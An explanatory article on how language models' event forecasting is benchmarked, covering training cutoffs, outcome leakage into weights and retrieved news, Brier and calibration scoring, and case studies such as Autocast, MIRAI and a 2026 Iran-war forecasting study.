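# Benchmarks of event forecasting by language models, and what leaked outcomes do to their scores

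## What a forecasting benchmark measures and why dates matter

A forecasting benchmark is a set of questions about events, such as elections, wars, drug approvals and inflation figures, with rules for scoring the answers. A language model gives a probability, such as 70%, that the answer to each question will be yes. The testers then compare each probability with what happened and average the results, usually over hundreds of questions.

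The most obvious reason to measure forecasting ability is that governments and companies already act on forecasts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) cites the Covid-19 forecasts of early 2020, which prompted local lockdowns, and economic forecasts that influence investment and hiring. Good human forecasters are scarce and expensive, so a model that matched them could cover far more questions. For AI researchers, forecasting is also useful as a test of general reasoning, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger argue in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, because it requires data gathering, causal thinking and a sense of probability. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, add that people will want truthful answers from models on questions too hard for people to check. Forecasting questions are good practice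 for this because they are hard to answer when asked but easy to mark later. AI safety funders have also supported the work. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus forecasting tournaments* lists $532,400, under potential risks from advanced AI, for contests between models and humans on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform.

### Three dates on a line

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked language models whether the first official estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the previous quarter. The models had to answer as of July 1, 2026. This is the *forecast date*, and a forecaster may use only information that was public by then. The answer became known on August 13, the *resolution date*, when the Office for National Statistics released the estimate. The quarter had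 already ended by July 1, but the question was still valid because the estimate was not yet public.

The other date belongs to the model. Its *training cutoff* is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contains nothing. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the models in the test, that is April 2026. So the dates fall in this order:

training cutoff (April) → forecast date (July 1) → resolution date (August 13)

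Now give the same question to a model whose training data runs to the end of 2026:

forecast date (July 1) → resolution date (August 13) → training cutoff (December)

The later model may have trained on news reports of the growth figure. If it answers 97% and is right, nobody can tell from the answer whether it predicted the figure or remembered it. The question tests foresight only if the model's training cutoff comes before the forecast date. A model with a late July cutoff could not have learned the outcome, but it might have trained on several weeks of news that a forecaster on July 1 lacked. Wang and colleagues therefore require the forecast date to come after the cutoff of every model they test.

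Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write the same requirement as a formula in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. A forecast made at time *t*, before the question resolves at time τ, estimates P(Z = 1 | I_t), where Z is the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and I_t is the information available strictly before *t*. A forecast that uses information outside I_t is inadmissible, even if it is accurate.

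### Waiting for the outcome, or looking back

The safest way to ensure that a model doesn't already know the outcome is to use a *live benchmark*, which collects forecasts before the outcome exists and scores them later. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard, but impractical for evaluating models quickly. Even on ForecastBench, a live benchmark with new questions every two weeks, Bastani and colleagues need about 50 days of predictions to rank a new model reliably. Models tested in different months are also harder to compare, because they answer different questions, some easier than others.

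In a *backtest*, a model forecasts events whose outcomes the testers already know. The testers can score the forecasts without waiting and give every model the same questions, and a developer can rerun the test after each change.

Backtest results are harder to trust than results from real-time forecasts. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared two ways of getting US inflation forecasts from ChatGPT. When the prompts simulated a forecast from the past, ChatGPT's accuracy was comparable to existing benchmarks. Forecasts collected in real time were largely inaccurate and stale. Some of that gap may have other causes, such as months that were harder to predict, but a central bank that had seen only the simulated forecasts would have greatly overestimated the tool's accuracy.

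The problem usually suspected is *leakage*, which occurs when the forecaster receives information from after the forecast date that bears on the outcome. Paleka and colleagues describe three ways this can happen.

- The model's weights, the numerical values that training adjusts, may encode the outcome because the training data ran past it.
- The documents a model retrieves, meaning those it searches for and reads before answering, may contain later text even under a date filter.
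- The question itself may give the answer away if someone wrote or selected it with the outcome in view.

### Autocast and how a backtest expires

Backtesting language models on world events goes back largely to Autocast, a dataset that Zou and colleagues released in 2022. An earlier dataset, ForecastQA, had relied on crowdworkers with no forecasting experience, and many of its questions were ambiguous or made no sense. Autocast instead used 6,707 questions from three public tournaments (Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell), along with the human crowd's forecast for each day a question was open. Zou and colleagues paired the questions with more than 200 gigabytes of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by publication date. Models could search these articles, except those published after a question had closed or resolved.

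The test questions resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022. On the yes-or-no questions, the best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 92% for the crowd's final forecast and 50% for guessing. That model was built on T5, a language model trained only on text from before 2020, so its weights could not have contained the outcomes.

The dated articles control what a model reads during the test, but not what it learned beforehand. Zou and colleagues noted that a model pre-trained on data from after mid-2021 would not be forecasting faithfully. Every current model has been trained on such data. The eight main models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 have training cutoffs between late 2025 and June 2026, according to their developers' statements or the researchers' estimates. All of Autocast's test questions had resolved more than three years before the earliest of those cutoffs.

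Any fixed set of questions eventually goes out of date in the same way. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives this as its reason for publishing a method for making new questions along with the questions themselves. The forecast date of a backtest has to keep moving forward to stay later than the training cutoffs of new models.

### Scoring a probability

Autocast's headline result was the share of questions answered correctly. That measure discards most of what a forecast contains, since 51% and 99% both count simply as "yes". Most later benchmarks use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. Lower is better. For the UK growth question, three possible forecasts would score as follows:

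| Forecast that growth exceeds 0.6% | Score if it does | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The 90% forecaster does very well or very badly, and the 50% forecaster scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report has no effect on the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

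Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*, and more obvious alternatives lack it. If the penalty were the plain distance from the outcome, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for answering honestly and 0.30 for saying 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the best report under such a rule is always 0% or 100%, unless the true chance is exactly 50%. The geopolitical forecasting competition in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) used Brier scores partly because they encourage honest answers. Its scores ran from 0 to 2, so those for yes-or-no questions need to be halved to compare them with the ones here.

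*Calibration* is a narrower property. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Calibeating* (2022) illustrates its limits with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while the other gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. Refinement measures how much outcomes vary among days that received the same forecast, and it accounts for all of the second forecaster's 0.25.

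Calibration can even rank a worse forecaster above a better one. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, one for each cardinal who might become pope. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% rather than the forecast 10%, so the informed forecaster looks less well calibrated. The informed forecaster does get the better Brier score, but only narrowly, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

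Calibration is still worth reporting, because anyone who weighs a probability against possible losses needs the number to be right. Wang and colleagues sort forecasts into ten bins by probability and average the gap between the predicted probability and how often the answer was yes. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came within a point of each other on overall accuracy, but the average gap was 0.058 for Astra and 0.110 for Opus.

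Those accuracy points are on the *Brier Index*, 100(1 − √Brier), a newer scale that Kučinskas and colleagues proposed because few people have a feel for squared probabilities. A perfect forecaster gets 100, a constant forecast of 50% gets 50, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time gets 0. The index is not a percentage of correct answers, since someone who always gives 51% to the outcome that occurs is on the right side every time but scores 51.

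The three first described the Index as strictly proper, then withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the Index reduces to the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. This incentive shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. In their example with ten independent questions, the best report is already very close to the honest one, and in benchmarks with hundreds of questions the difference hardly matters.

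### Compared with what?

A score means little unless we know what a forecaster would have scored by answering every question with the base rate, the share of questions that resolved yes. On the 287 questions that Wang and colleagues posed for July 1, the top agent had a Brier Index of 58.4. The base rate was 62%, and giving that answer every time would have scored about 51.5. In their earlier set of 300 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, the base rate was only 22%. Giving that answer every time would have scored 58.4, the same as the top agent's score on the July set.

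A forecaster who always states the true base rate *b* gets an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. Lower scores are better, so forecasters can score well on a benchmark full of unlikely events with little skill. Such a benchmark also leaves little room to show skill. At a base rate of one in twenty, even perfect forecasts would improve on the base-rate score by only 0.0475 per question on average.

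The most useful reference is a *crowd forecast*, which is the combined probability of many human forecasters or the price on a prediction market. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast's Brier score with that of the crowd's median at the same moment, which removes much of the effect of question difficulty. If a forecaster said 80% when the crowd said 60% and the event happened, their scores are 0.04 and 0.16, so the forecaster beat the crowd by 0.12. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a related correction used by ForecastBench, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from its score and then adds back the average difficulty.

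Comparing a model with a human crowd is fair only if the model has not seen the crowd's forecast and both sets of forecasts are treated the same way. Bastani and colleagues found that when they included market prices in the prompt, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions in which a model appeared to do slightly better than the human crowd, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). However, the researchers had statistically adjusted the model's probabilities but not the crowd's. Without the adjustment, the model scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's score.

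Margins this small are common. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with long records of forecasting better than nearly everyone else, and 0.101 for the best model. That gap had probably closed by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the five leading models scored between 57.2 and 58.4 on the Brier Index.

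Very little leakage can produce a difference that large. Suppose a model that would have an Index of 57.5 without leakage had learned the outcomes of one question in twenty, of ordinary difficulty, and answered those perfectly. Its mean Brier score would fall from 0.181 to 0.172 and its Index would rise to 58.6, enough to put it ahead of all five.

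## How MIRAI tests prediction of international events

*MIRAI* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a backtest of whether language models can predict what one country will do toward another on a given day, such as threaten it, send it aid or visit it. It was released in July 2024, when GPT-4o was OpenAI's newest model. MIRAI generates its questions automatically from a database of news events, whereas Autocast used questions people had written for tournaments. MIRAI also tests *agents*, which are models that call software tools to look things up before they answer.

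The models in the original test are long obsolete, but the paper prints its prompts, its tools and two complete runs, so we can check how the models reached an answer in those runs. Many benchmark papers don't allow this. Xu and colleagues mention a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which omitted the agent's scaffold (the prompts and tools around the model).

### From news reports to event codes

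MIRAI represents every event as a date, an acting country, a relation and a target country. For example, the record (2023-11-03, AUS, 036, CHN) means that on November 3, 2023, Australia expressed an intent to meet or negotiate with China. In this case, Australia's leader had announced a visit.

The number 036 comes from CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a scheme for classifying political events. CAMEO has 20 broad categories with two-digit codes, from 01, "make public statement", to 20, "engage in unconventional mass violence". A third digit marks a narrower type. For example, category 03, "express intent to cooperate", includes 033 for promises of material aid and 036 for promises to meet. MIRAI uses 149 of these three-digit codes. CAMEO also classifies relations as cooperation or conflict, and as words or deeds.

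The events come from GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone), a project that monitors news media around the world and updates its records every 15 minutes. GDELT uses software to extract the countries and actions mentioned in the news, and the software makes mistakes. One record for November 1, 2023, lists Australia as arresting or detaining someone from China. According to a headline in the database from about the same day, the Australian prime minister would raise the case of an imprisoned blogger on his trip to China. The software may well have swapped the two countries.

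Ye and colleagues filtered the records from January through November 2023 to reduce such errors. They dropped domestic events and the most detailed level of codes, which had more extraction errors. To prevent leakage, they kept only events whose date matched the publication date of the source article. They also required at least 50 different news sources to mention an event in a day. That left 991,759 records, many of which describe the same event. The records cover 59,161 distinct events and come with 296,630 news articles.

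The test questions all come from events in November 2023, which had to pass a stricter filter of at least 100 mentions in a day and at least five downloaded articles. This cut the month's 7,385 distinct events to 2,136. Grouping those by date and pair of countries, and hiding the relation, produced 705 queries with an average of three correct codes each.

The stricter filter can cause correct predictions to be scored as wrong. If Australia criticized China on some day in November and only 80 outlets reported it, the criticism is missing from the answer key, and an agent that predicted it loses points. The queries also give agents information that a forecaster could not have had the day before. Each query exists because something widely reported happened between those two countries on that day, so "nothing" is never the correct answer.

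### One query from start to finish

In one of the printed runs, GPT-4o predicted what Australia would do toward China on November 3, 2023. The forecast date was November 2, and the agent could look up events and articles only through that day. It worked in a loop known as ReAct, in which the model writes down its reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again. The limit was 20 rounds, and this run took 12.

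1. The agent began by counting everything Australia had done toward China since January. The most common codes were 042, making a visit (32 times), and 036, expressing an intent to meet (30). Then came unspecified consultations (040, 17 times), economic cooperation (061, 16), negotiation (046, 12) and hosting a visit (043, 11). Another 23 codes appeared six times or fewer.
2. It then searched for news since October 1 and got ten headlines. Most concerned the prime minister's coming trip to China, along with trade disputes and the imprisoned blogger. The agent opened none of the articles.
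3. It spent most of the remaining rounds looking up what the codes meant. It had guessed that 043 meant "apologize" and 046 "praise or endorse", and the lookups corrected both. Three rounds went to empty tool calls.
4. It answered with six codes: 036, 040, 042, 043, 046 and 061.

The answer key had three codes: 036 (intent to meet), 042 (a visit) and 172 ("impose administrative sanctions"). The agent predicted the first two but missed the sanctions, and it also predicted four codes that weren't in the key.

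### Scoring a list of codes

MIRAI doesn't ask for probabilities, so the Brier score doesn't apply, and a code the agent was sure of counts the same as one it was guessing at. The main measure is *F1*, which combines two simpler ones. *Precision* is the share of predicted codes that are correct, here 2 of 6. *Recall* is the share of correct codes that the agent predicted, here 2 of 3. F1 is their harmonic mean:

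F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.33 × 0.67 / (0.33 + 0.67) = 0.44

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. An agent that listed all 149 codes would have perfect recall on this query, but its precision would be 3 in 149 and its F1 would be 0.04. For the 20 broad categories, GPT-4o predicted 03, 04 and 06, while the answer key had 03, 04 and 17, so its F1 was 0.67. MIRAI averages F1 over the queries and multiplies by 100.

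The other measure, *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, ignores individual codes and compares proportions. If P(i) is the share of actual relations in class *i* and Q(i) the share of predicted ones, then

KL = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

and zero means that the proportions match. In the Australian example, two of the three actual relations were cooperative and one was conflict. In the second printed run, GPT-4o could write whole Python programs instead of making one tool call at a time, and it predicted seven cooperative codes and one conflict code. Its divergence is 2/3 × log(0.667/0.875) + 1/3 × log(0.333/0.125), or about 0.15 with natural logarithms.

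In the first run, the agent predicted only cooperation, so Q is zero for conflict and the formula gives infinity. The published averages are finite, so they must depend on some adjustment for empty classes. They probably reflect mostly how often an agent left out a whole class. The scores below are F1 because it is easier to interpret.

### Most of the score came from past event records

The first experiment gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, different sets of tools and ran it five times on all 705 queries. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across runs.

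| What GPT-3.5 could use | F1, broad categories | F1, three-digit codes |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, immediate answer | 18.8 ± 6.9 | 3.5 ± 0.8 |
| No tools, step-by-step reasoning | 26.7 ± 4.1 | 10.5 ± 0.7 |
| News articles only | 21.8 ± 2.3 | 5.4 ± 1.3 |
| Event records only | 41.4 ± 1.7 | 26.9 ± 1.9 |
| Both, one tool call at a time | 44.2 ± 4.0 | 29.6 ± 3.7 |
| Both, writing programs | 25.9 ± 2.2 | 12.6 ± 1.7 |

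(The paper's introduction credits the 29.6 to GPT-4o, but the experiment that produced it used GPT-3.5.)

Ye and colleagues conclude that agents need diverse tools. The table supports this for event records but only weakly for news. Adding news to the event records raised the score by 2.7 points, less than one standard deviation of the combined result. GPT-3.5 did worse with news alone than when it reasoned without tools.

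Ye and colleagues suggest that the articles added noise and made the prompts too long. How agents read the news may also matter. The search tool returns only headlines, and in a separate analysis of GPT-4o, answering straight after a headline search was associated with wrong answers, while opening an article first was associated with right ones. *Forecasting Future International Events* (2024), which introduced a dataset for predicting relations between countries from news text, also concludes that better selection of articles could significantly improve accuracy. The poor result for news may therefore reflect how GPT-3.5 searched more than how useful news is.

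Another part of the gap probably comes from knowledge of the CAMEO codes rather than foresight. The prompt for the runs without tools explains the format of the codes but doesn't list them, and even GPT-4o guessed several meanings wrong in the Australian example. A model that correctly expected a visit but gave the wrong code would get no credit. Event records show the agent which codes GDELT uses for a pair of countries, and this alone should raise the score.

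### Four models compared

The second experiment compared four models on 100 of the queries, chosen to balance dates, continents and types of relation. Each model could use both news and event records. The scores are for three-digit codes.

| Model | Listed training cutoff | One tool call at a time | Writing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Not given | 6.6 ± 2.3 | 4.6 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 27.9 ± 3.6 | 14.4 ± 2.6 |
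| GPT-4 Turbo | December 2023 | 30.0 ± 1.9 | 28.7 ± 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 32.6 ± 2.7 | 32.8 ± 6.4 |

GPT-4o came first both ways, but its leads are small for such noisy scores. With five runs per model, variation between runs gives a standard error of about 2 points on its 4.7-point lead over GPT-3.5, and about 1.5 points on its 2.6-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo. That variation could explain the smaller lead, but probably not all of the larger one. Using only 100 queries adds uncertainty that the standard deviations don't include.

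Some of the ranking also reflects how well the models use software. When Mistral-7B, a small open model, had to write programs, 45 of its 100 runs ended in a series of invalid commands, compared with 4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also gathered more information than GPT-3.5. Using single tool calls, it averaged 8.8 rounds per query, compared with 2.5 for GPT-3.5.

Ye and colleagues then tried to improve Mistral-7B's forecasts by sampling several answers to each query. With ten samples its score reached 33.9, above GPT-4o's. But this score counts only the best of the ten answers to each query, and only someone who already knows the outcome can pick that answer. The result shows that the samples included good answers, not that Mistral-7B could forecast as well as GPT-4o. A fairer method, which keeps only codes that appear in more than two samples, also improved the score.

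### Looking further ahead

The Australian query looked one day ahead. Ye and colleagues also tested horizons of 7, 30 and 90 days by hiding the most recent records from the agent. F1 fell and KL divergence rose as the horizon grew. The researchers recommend 30 or 90 days for a thorough test, because at one or seven days the agent can rely on recent news, which is often very informative.

The training cutoff is a bigger problem at longer horizons, though. A 90-day horizon puts the forecast date for a November query between August 3 and September 1, 2023. A model with GPT-4o's listed cutoff of October 2023 may have trained on news from the weeks that the database hides. This would inflate the scores of long-range forecasts, so the measured decline at longer horizons would be too small.

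All four models did best on verbal cooperation, such as visits and promises to meet, and on material conflict, such as fighting. Ye and colleagues explain that verbal cooperation is common in the data and that armed conflicts tend to continue between the same countries. The models did worse on more abrupt events, such as signing a formal agreement or releasing prisoners.

### How well would repeating the past do?

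If the easiest events to predict are those that keep happening, a forecaster might do well by predicting that recent events will repeat. Ye and colleagues don't report such a baseline, but both runs printed in their paper suggest it would be competitive.

In the first run, GPT-4o predicted the six most common codes in the count from its first step. In the run with programs, it retrieved Australia's 30 most recent acts toward China, found eight different codes among them, and predicted all eight. That answer, which includes the arrest code that GDELT may have assigned to the wrong country, scores 0.36. Both agents read the headlines and wrote several paragraphs of diplomatic analysis, but a simple count would have produced the same two lists.

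A shorter list would have done better. This is what an agent would have scored on the Australian query by naming only the most common past codes:

| Number of codes named | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

This is a single query, and nobody could have known in advance that two codes was the best number. But the baseline would take only a few lines of code, and running it on all 705 queries would show how much of the 29.6 requires a language model. I would guess not much, based on the scores with event records alone, but that evidence is indirect.

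Repeating the past fails when relations change, which is when a good forecaster would be most useful. Ye and colleagues open their paper with such a case, in which an agent predicted diplomatic cooperation from Australia toward China for November 18, two weeks after the first query. The actual relations were disapproval and accusation. They attribute the error to the agent's relying too much on recent news of the prime minister's visit, despite long-standing tensions between the two countries. The counts would not have helped either, because through November 2 they contained one accusation by Australia and no criticism or denunciation.

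### Did the models already know what happened?

Like Autocast's dated articles, MIRAI's database controls only what a model reads during the test. GPT-4 Turbo's listed cutoff of December 2023 falls after the whole test month, so it may have seen the test events in training. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the benchmark still challenges models to retrieve facts and reason from them. That is a fair defense of MIRAI as a test of research skills, but GPT-4 Turbo's score may partly reflect memory of the events rather than forecasting.

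The ranking is some evidence that memorized outcomes did not decide the results. If they had, GPT-4 Turbo should have come first, since it is the only model with a listed training cutoff after November. It came second to GPT-4o, so any advantage from memory was too small to outweigh whatever else made GPT-4o better.

But the ranking can't rule out leakage. For example, 2 of GPT-4 Turbo's 30 points could have come from memory. Without them it would score 28, the same as GPT-3.5, and the apparent progress between the two models would be due to leakage. GPT-4o's score may also be inflated, because its listed cutoff is only a month before the test events and researchers have found that it had information about some events after that cutoff. Mistral-7B has no listed cutoff. Only GPT-3.5, with a cutoff two years before the test, is reasonably safe from leakage.

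Running every model without tools would help settle the matter, because a model without access to the database can draw only on what it learned in training. Ye and colleagues report such runs only for GPT-3.5, the model least likely to have learned the answers. Their appendices describe how the other models' runs ended and what errors those models made, but give no scores for them without tools.

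A good version of this test would need to list the CAMEO codes in the prompt, because a model that had memorized an event might otherwise fail to give its code. It would also need a comparison month after every model's cutoff, such as January 2024. GPT-4 Turbo may beat GPT-3.5 without tools simply because it has more knowledge of world politics. If its lead were much larger for November than for January, memory would be the more likely explanation, although fresher background knowledge could account for some of the difference. Abrupt events would be especially informative. For example, a model trained on reports of the hostage releases in Gaza in late November 2023 would be more likely to predict code 084, "return or release", on the right days. The test could instead replace the country names so that a model can't recognize the case.

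Published MIRAI results for newer models are hard to find, though recent work still cites the benchmark, including *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents by reinforcement learning. The original queries have expired in the same way as Autocast's, but the method could produce a new test from a later month of GDELT records.

### A war after the training cutoffs

A more direct solution is to choose an event that happened after the models' training ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) does this with the conflict that began when Israel and the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026. They finished the paper on March 18, while the war was ongoing.

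They picked 11 turning points between February 27 and March 6, using news coverage and informal interviews with five people in the Middle East. For each, they wrote three to five questions whose outcomes could be checked later, 42 in all, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. They also asked five open-ended questions at every turning point. The test is still closer to a backtest than to a live benchmark, because they chose the turning points after seeing which events had mattered.

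Each prompt contained news from 12 outlets, and the models did no searching of their own. The articles were all published before the turning point and were listed newest first, up to a limit of 480,000 characters. The pool grew from 158 articles at the first turning point to 1,787 at the last. Five models answered each question once: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Two researchers read the answers and extracted the probabilities by hand. They counted an event as having happened if it occurred before a fixed date at least a week later.

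Li and colleagues scored each forecast as 1 minus its distance from the outcome, so higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.50. The average was 0.72, and the models ranged from 0.63 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Gemini and Qwen. These differences are weak evidence of skill because a score based on plain distance rewards exaggeration, and Li and colleagues warn that a more assertive style can raise it. They give no base-rate or crowd forecast for comparison, and present the numbers as a supplement to their reading of the models' arguments.

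The differences between topics are more informative, though they are based on few questions. The models averaged 0.79 on economic effects, such as gas prices after Qatar halted production, and 0.74 on the outbreak of fighting. They averaged 0.67 on whether the war would draw in other countries or cross new thresholds, and the same on Iran's leadership and diplomacy. Li and colleagues suggest that economic consequences follow clearer causal chains than political decisions do.

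Individual forecasts were mixed. The published scores imply that on February 27, the day before the strikes, the models put the chance of direct US strikes on Iran at 75% to 90%. On a separate question, they gave a 36% to 65% chance that the US might prioritize sanctions or diplomacy over military action. GPT-5.4 gave 75% for strikes and 60% for sanctions or diplomacy, which is hard to reconcile even if the two aren't exact opposites. The models did worst on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, giving an average chance of about 82% to something that had not happened by the time of scoring.

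In open-ended answers before the strikes, the models predicted a fairly quick diplomatic settlement. By the last turning point in the war, they mostly predicted a fragile pause within four to eight weeks and a lasting resolution that would take months or years. None predicted a world war in the traditional sense.

Choosing a recent war greatly reduced the risk that the models had learned the outcomes in training, but at least one of them still seems to have had later information. One question, set on February 28, was whether Iran would retaliate for the strikes. In its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed as background that Iran had already fired missiles at US bases in five countries. It also said that Mojtaba Khamenei had become supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to March 3.

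The most likely source of a leak is the news in the prompt. Li and colleagues filtered articles by publication time, but they extracted some of the text by following links to the outlets' websites. If an outlet had updated a story under its original date, the later version could have passed the filter. They don't discuss this problem. Claude put the chance of retaliation at 95%, the highest estimate of the five models, and received the best score on that question.

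## How outcomes get into a model's weights

A model can learn the answer to a benchmark question without seeing the question. For example, Wang and colleagues ask about UK growth in the second quarter of 2026. Reporters would have covered the figure when it came out on August 13, and later articles about interest rates or the pound might mention it in passing. A model trained on any of that text could learn the figure.

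Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, trace this to a common cause. Events after the forecast date decide the outcome, and the same events produce the text that later models train on:

later events → outcome of the question

later events → news and other text → training data → model's forecast

The forecast can therefore match the outcome for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. Zhang and Stadie distinguish *answer leakage*, in which the model has memorized the outcome, from *evidence leakage*, in which it has learned later information that makes the outcome easier to guess without stating it. For the growth question, a late July report of strong retail sales would be evidence leakage, since a forecaster on July 1 could not have read it.

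Most checks for contaminated benchmarks miss this because they look for copies of test items. Some search the training data for long runs of words that match a question, and others test whether a model assigns a suspiciously high probability to an item's exact wording. These checks suit mathematics tests, where the main danger is that someone has posted the problems and solutions online. But an article about interest rates shares almost no wording with the growth question, so a search for copies would find nothing. To remove the leak, a developer would have to remove everything written about the world after the forecast date. Testers therefore rely on training cutoffs.

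### What a stated cutoff covers

Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date. Paleka and colleagues point out that these dates are not meant to separate training data from test questions. A cutoff may describe only *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers then tune the model on newer material, such as records of which answers users preferred, which can contain a small amount of information from after the cutoff.

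According to *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable through February 2025 but that its training data runs to July 2025. A tester who used the February date would treat questions from March to July as safe from leakage, although the model had trained on text from those months.

GPT-6 Astra has a similar gap. OpenAI states a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, but its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives August 6 as the latest date on which OpenAI collected training data. Wang and colleagues relied on the April date for their July 1 test. Astra can't have trained on the growth figure itself, which came out a week after the last collection date, but it could have trained on some July news. The summary doesn't show how much, because text collected in August may have been written years earlier.

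Other developers disclose even less. Paleka and colleagues note that Mistral reports no explicit cutoff for its models. Li and colleagues found none for the four Qwen models they tested and only partial information for DeepSeek's V4.1, including a crawl period of roughly 2024 to 2026.

Later facts can also reach a model through its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai, which included the fact that Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, after the model's November 2024 cutoff. Later facts in a system prompt affect a backtest in the same way as later facts in the weights.

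### GPT-4o and the Biden–Xi meeting

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, is the best-known example of a model that apparently has later information in its weights. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. They then added a system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023 and asked again. GPT-4o correctly answered that the two had met on November 15, 2023, at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. The meeting was not announced until November 8, after the stated cutoff.

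Paleka and colleagues don't treat this as confirmed leakage. The press was already discussing a possible visit by Xi in October 2023, so the model could have guessed November 15 as the most likely date. The new system prompt may also have encouraged it to guess.

The first answer isn't good evidence of ignorance either, because models often decline to answer when they know something. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial news from January to September 2026. When it had to choose one of four options, it was right 54% of the time, about twice the rate for guessing. When it could also answer "I don't know", it did so 96% of the time, even though four of the nine months fell before its stated cutoff. A tester who asks a model what it knows about a period may therefore underestimate what it knows.

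### Measuring where knowledge thins out

Several groups now estimate cutoffs from models' behavior. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model write about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict, such as the question of who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024. They then put each model's answers in date order and looked for sudden drops in quality.

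Many models' scores dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Scores for a version of GPT-3.5 dropped first in September 2021, its stated cutoff, and again in April 2022, which suggests that it had partial knowledge of the seven months in between. The cutoffs models reported for themselves were often far off. Grok 4's was about a year earlier than both its developer's date and the measured one.

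Pęzik and colleagues also tested the version of GPT-4o from the Biden–Xi example. Its answers got worse for events from the end of October 2023, which matches its stated cutoff. But it declined to answer 99% of questions about later events, so the test doesn't show whether it knew about them.

FinCutBench avoids that problem by making models choose an answer. It has 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, covering Chinese and US markets, economic data and policy. Li and colleagues fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, declines, and then stays at a low level. The table gives the first month at the low level for each model.

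| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | First month at low level | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
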